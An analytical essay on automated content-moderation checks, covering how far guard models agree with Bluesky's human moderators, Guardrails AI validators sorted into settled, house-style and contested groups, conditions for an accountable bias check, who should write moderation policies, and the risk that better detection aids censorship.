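| Two researchers and Bluesky's moderators, in pairs | Whether a post is rude | 83% to 92% |
| Seven models with Bluesky's moderators | Whether a post is rude | 84% to 91% |
| Two researchers with each other | Violations of Bluesky's policy | 0.81, corrected for chance |
| Gemma 4 with Qwen 3.5 | Posts that Bluesky had already labelled | 0.78, corrected for chance |
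| Each model with itself, given more or less of the policy | Violations of Bluesky's policy | 95% to 96% |

Chance agreement inflates all the percentages for rudeness. Two raters who each called 40% of the posts rude at random would agree 52% of the time (0.4² + 0.6²). The figures of 0.81 and 0.78 don't show that people are more consistent, because they use different corrections and the lower one comes from the posts on which models agreed least. On this evidence, current models agree with human moderators about as well as human moderators agree with one another.

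Agreement has limited value if the verdicts are poor. On random posts, Majumdar and colleagues' best model, Gemini 3.5, had an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's existing system. But the researchers considered 45% of the posts Gemini flagged to be safe. Llama Guard, which Meta trained for safety checks, scored 0.14, while the general model it was built from scored 0.44.

These figures also don't show that models treat similar texts alike. *Guarding the Meaning* measured how often at least one paraphrase of a reply reversed a guard model's verdict. This happened for less than 1% of the replies that the six models had confidently scored as safe, but for between 36% and 75% of those they had confidently scored as unsafe. In one example, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" scored 0.98 for safety and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" scored 0.41, although the two aren't quite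 equivalent, since only the second implies that the user proposed something unsafe. The models are older than those in the Bluesky studies, but a developer should test whether paraphrasing changes a model's verdicts before promising equal treatment.

In *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*, Feerst raises a more basic objection to valuing consistency, warning against confusing "a subjectivity problem for an accuracy problem". If fifty people can't agree on whether a post is hateful, automation only produces the same disputed outcomes faster and in greater volume. The objection is persuasive about whether a verdict is right, but it leaves out the value of being able to predict the verdict, just as drivers benefit from knowing a speed limit even if they think it is too low.

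Feerst's warning applies mainly to hard cases. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) asked people and models to choose between two posts containing slurs. The models made the same choice as the person 84% to 97% of the time when the slurs differed most in offensiveness, but 49% to 60% of the time when both posts contained the same slur. Guessing would give about 50%. A fixed check is therefore easiest to defend when most of the texts it checks are clear cases.

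### Three groups of ethical checks

Hart thought that rules work well when one feature of an act nearly always outweighs everything else about it. Legislators can prohibit killing, with a few exceptions such as self-defence, because very little else about a killing changes our view of it. Rules also suit conventions whose content hardly matters, such as which side of the road to drive on. They work badly for questions of reasonable care, because the competing interests vary unpredictably from case to case.

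Ethical checks divide in much the same way. Some cover matters on which nearly everyone agrees or the law is settled. Some enforce an organisation's chosen house style. Others are presented as detecting a contested moral property. Guardrails AI's Hub has examples of all three, along with validators whose group depends on the policy a developer supplies.

| Group | Validators on the Hub | Whether a bare pass or fail is defensible |
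|---|---|---|
| Settled | Secrets Present, Detect PII | Yes, with a list of exceptions |
| House style | Politeness Check, Competitor Check, Sky Validator, Profanity Free, Restrict To Topic | Yes, if the message claims only that the text breaks the firm's rule |
| Contested | Bias Check, Toxic Language, Toxic Language LLM | Not under their present names |
| Depends on the policy | LLM Critic, Llama Guard, Shield Gemma | Depends on what the developer writes |

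Secrets Present searches for patterns that match passwords and similar keys, and Detect PII looks for personal information such as phone numbers. Almost nobody thinks a chatbot should reveal a customer's password, so the check only has to get detection right. Pass/fail suits these checks because they are barely ethical ones, since "contains a phone number" describes a text without evaluating it. The exceptions, such as the bank's own helpline number, are few enough to list.

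Feerst points out that very few kinds of content are clearly illegal, so the law settles fewer cases than one might expect. Child sexual abuse material is clearly illegal, but even there the hard part is finding it without ruining the lives of people the software wrongly flags. Software can misidentify content even when what it looks for is certainly wrong, so a person should review the match before anyone is accused.

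The bank can set its own house style, so its check can truthfully report "breaks our style guide". But a rule can be bad even if the check reports violations accurately. Sky Validator blocks negative statements about Sky Electric, so a customer who asks whether the company's heaters are dangerous might get no answer even if they are. A rule also stops being purely a matter of house style when a firm applies it to other people's speech. The bank may choose its chatbot's tone, but if it used the same check to rate its employees' emails, it could penalise people who write in a second language.

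Bias Check belongs with the contested checks because passing it is supposed to mean that a text is "free from biases", and a firm can't make that true by deciding it. Toxic Language is harder to classify. Its stated purpose on the Hub is to keep communications "professional and appropriate", which describes a house style. If Guardrails AI renamed it "Unprofessional Language" and changed the error message to match, the verdict would be a much weaker claim, even with the same classifier.

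### What an acceptable check for bias would need

A firm may have good reason to check for bias. A recruitment service, for example, can't ignore whether its chatbot insults older applicants. It could still use a fixed pass/fail check if it published enough information for people to understand what the verdict means and dispute it.

| Condition | Possible entry for a replacement for Bias Check |
|---|---|
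| A name that states what it tests | "Breaks our policy on generalisations about groups, version 3, as judged by model Y" |
| A named owner | Head of applicant services |
| A threshold with its rationale | 0.8, because withholding a harmless reply is four times as bad as sending one that breaks the policy |
| Version records | "Model Y replaced model X on 1 March. 212 of 10,000 test verdicts changed." |
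| Results by language | "Tested in English and Polish. Do not use for other languages." |
| A route of appeal | A person who can overturn the verdict and who replies within five days |

The check's name matters most. Ana and Ben disagree about whether the question about men is biased, but they could both accept that it breaks version 3 of a policy and then argue about whether the policy is good. The threshold of 0.8 follows from the cost formula and makes sense only if the score is calibrated.

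Hartmann and colleagues propose ten requirements for any successor to Perspective API. Five are technical: record versions so that others can repeat a result, state what the tool measures and where it doesn't apply, account for context, report how much people agree, and validate each language separately. The other five concern governance: independence from any vendor, openness to audit, a definition written with affected communities, published audits and corrections, and funding from more than one source. They wrote these for research tools, and a bank doesn't need to make its politeness check independent of vendors. But most of the list applies to a check presented as detecting bias in general, because that is the kind of claim researchers make.

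Some organisations already meet some of the listed requirements, though not for toxicity. The research group EleutherAI maintains the lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used collection of tests for language models. Each test has a version number, which contributors raise whenever a change would make old and new results incomparable. MLCommons, a non-profit organisation with members from industry, universities and civil society, maintains a public safety benchmark in numbered versions. It also took over Dynabench, a testing platform, from Meta in 2022, which kept the project running after its founder left, whereas Perspective will close when its founder withdraws.

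Hartmann and colleagues found no toxicity classifier that both records its versions properly and states clearly what it measures. For example, OpenAI can change the model behind the name "omni-moderation-latest" in its moderation service. Published reasons for thresholds are also rare. flowxai explains how it chose 0.77, but Chakrabarti and colleagues note that even systems with public categories often set their thresholds using severity data that outsiders can't examine. The Hub's language filter lists only English.

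Two of the conditions are harder to meet than they look. A check that considers context needs information about who is speaking and to whom, so the firm must store more personal data about the people it hopes to protect. And people can appeal only decisions they know about. A forum user notices when a post disappears, but a job applicant never sees the draft that the software withheld. The recruitment service would have to tell applicants when it withholds a reply, and review a sample of failures itself.

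### Whether a written policy only moves the judgment

Hartmann and colleagues object that guard models which read a policy only shift the contested choice of definition to whoever writes the prompt, and that developers keep no better records of prompts than of models.

Moving to a written prompt is still an improvement if the firm publishes it, because an applicant can read the prompt and object to a specific sentence. They can't do that with a definition spread across thousands of labels by unknown raters. But publication is far from universal. For example, Bluesky doesn't disclose the rules its human moderators use for rudeness, intolerance and threats, so Majumdar and colleagues couldn't give those rules to their models.

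The objection is stronger when applied to the model, which has to interpret the policy. Majumdar and colleagues divided Bluesky's policy into 177 rules and asked models which ones supported their verdicts. Gemma 4 never cited about half of them. Some of those rules may not have applied to any post. But when Gemma 4 called a post rude and Qwen 3.5 called it safe under the same policy, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen cited the exceptions. Hart would have expected this, because rules for interpreting a rule need interpretation too.

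More detailed policies still help. Adding specific rules and exceptions roughly halved the share of random posts that the models flagged and brought their verdicts closer to the researchers'. This is consistent with 95% of verdicts staying the same, since most posts are harmless under any version of the policy. If a model flags 8% of posts with a short policy and 4% with a long one, 96% of its verdicts may be the same under both.

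Some guard models hardly respond to a policy. Giving Llama Guard the full policy text did not close its gap with the general model. Only three of the 11 systems that Chakrabarti and colleagues compared were designed to take a policy from the user. A name such as "breaks policy version 3" would be misleading for the other eight, and even for those three the name should include the model.

### Who should write the rule

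The vendor knows the model best, but it has had no contact with the applicants. It can reasonably supply the software, test results and sample policies. However, if thousands of products use its default definition of bias unchanged, the vendor has decided what counts as bias for people who can't hold it accountable.

The deploying firm has the best claim to decide what its own chatbot may say, because customers and courts can hold it responsible for the chatbot's words. Its claim is weaker when the check depends on claims about other people. A firm that wants to define bias against older applicants should ask some older applicants. Hartmann and colleagues want communities to help write such definitions, and say that this doesn't require consensus as long as the record preserves the disagreement. Someone still has to choose who speaks for a community, and its members may disagree about that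 too.

Users can sometimes decide for themselves what to filter. On Bluesky, anyone can run a moderation service, and each user chooses which ones to subscribe to. One person can hide rude posts while another reads them, and neither has to accept the other's idea of rudeness. This works for choosing what to see, but it does little for someone threatened by a post, because hiding it from them doesn't hide it from readers who might act on it.

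Hart describes an arrangement that combines several of these. A legislature requires an industry to charge a "fair rate", and a specialist body then holds an inquiry, hears arguments and decides what counts as fair in that industry. The recruitment service could likewise commit publicly to fair treatment, take evidence from applicants, and only then write the rule its software applies. The rule would still be a compromise between interests, but the people affected would have been heard before it was first used.

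### Better detection and censorship

Behrensen (2023), in *Improving AI-mediated Hate Speech Detection*, argues that checks that could accurately follow a written policy and interpret hints and code words would create a genuine moral dilemma. Platforms need such tools because people often disguise hatred to get past filters. But dissidents in countries such as China, Iran and Russia also rely on coded language, and a model that can decode a racist message can decode theirs. Behrensen concludes that there are good reasons both to improve the technology and to leave its flaws alone.

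A check can have a name, an owner and a version number and still enforce an unjust rule. The conditions for an acceptable check only make clear what it enforces. Russia, for example, suppresses criticism of its war as "defamation of the military", and a government could publish that policy, number it and apply it with perfect consistency.

One reply to Behrensen is that censors need accuracy less than platforms do. A government that doesn't mind blocking innocent posts can use a list of words, which wouldn't be enough for a forum that wants to protect its members' speech. But accuracy also helps censors, because it lets them anger fewer people. Blocking every post that mentions a city square angers shopkeepers and commuters, whereas removing only the calls to protest there may go almost unnoticed.

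Holding the technology back has also become harder since 2023. OpenAI and the makers of CoPE have released models that apply whatever policy a user writes, and CoPE runs on a single consumer graphics card. Developers can still choose which improvements to publish next. Teaching a model to recognise reclaimed slurs in English, for example, would help a censor in Tehran very little. The ability to decode veiled insults in Persian could help that censor a great deal, but Persian speakers who face such insults need it too.
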